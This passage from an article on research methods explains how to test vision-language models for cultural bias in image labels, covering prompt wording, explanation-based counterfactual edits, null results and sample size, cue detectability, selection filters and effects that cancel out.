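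The prompt's wording also affects how to interpret the answers. The forced-choice instructions told the models to judge as people in society might, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes". A model that picks the male version as the higher earner may be describing a common stereotype, as instructed, instead of relying on one. Chen and colleagues say that other wordings gave similar results, and some models also recommended different salaries for different faces when the prompt only put them in the role of a hiring manager. For the frying pan, a neutral question such as "Is this a wok or a frying pan?" avoids the problem.

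A model's own explanation can suggest which cue to test. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) edits the image to change something named in the model's explanation, then checks whether the model's answers remain consistent with that explanation. If the explanation for the answer "wok" is the noodles, but the model gives the same answer without them, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

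### What a null result means

Suppose the effect of culture is 0.02 with a confidence interval of −0.12 to 0.16. The result is not statistically significant, but an effect of 0.15, which would raise the odds of "wok" by 16%, is still possible. To support a claim that culture has no important effect, the researcher has to decide in advance how large an effect would matter and show that the whole interval lies below that size. The number of photographs needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect δ is about

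n = 7.84 × (s / δ)²

With a standard deviation of 1.0, this is about 200 photographs for an effect of 0.2 and about 800 for an effect of 0.1.

The model must also be able to detect the cue. If a vision-language model cannot identify a kitchen as Chinese, a finding that the kitchen doesn't affect its label is weak evidence about whether it uses representations of countries. Thoughtworks reports that the models tested on Cultural Counterfactuals identified religion and nationality more easily than socioeconomic status, so a null result for income would be the hardest to interpret. For a fixed-label classifier, the researcher can check whether the activations separate Chinese kitchens from Italian ones.

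The choice of pictures can also hide an effect. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which ran a different kind of test, kept only pairs of pictures for which the model answered correctly both before and after the change. That suits a study of how a model arrives at correct answers. In the wok test, the same filter would remove every photograph in which the noodles had changed the label, so the researcher should require a correct answer only for the original photograph.

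Two effects can also cancel out. A Chinese kitchen might raise the "wok" logit by 0.3 through a representation of China and lower it by 0.3 because its darker walls hide the rim of the pan. The total effect would be zero, but mediation analysis would show an indirect effect of 0.3, and the bias could appear in a brighter kitchen.
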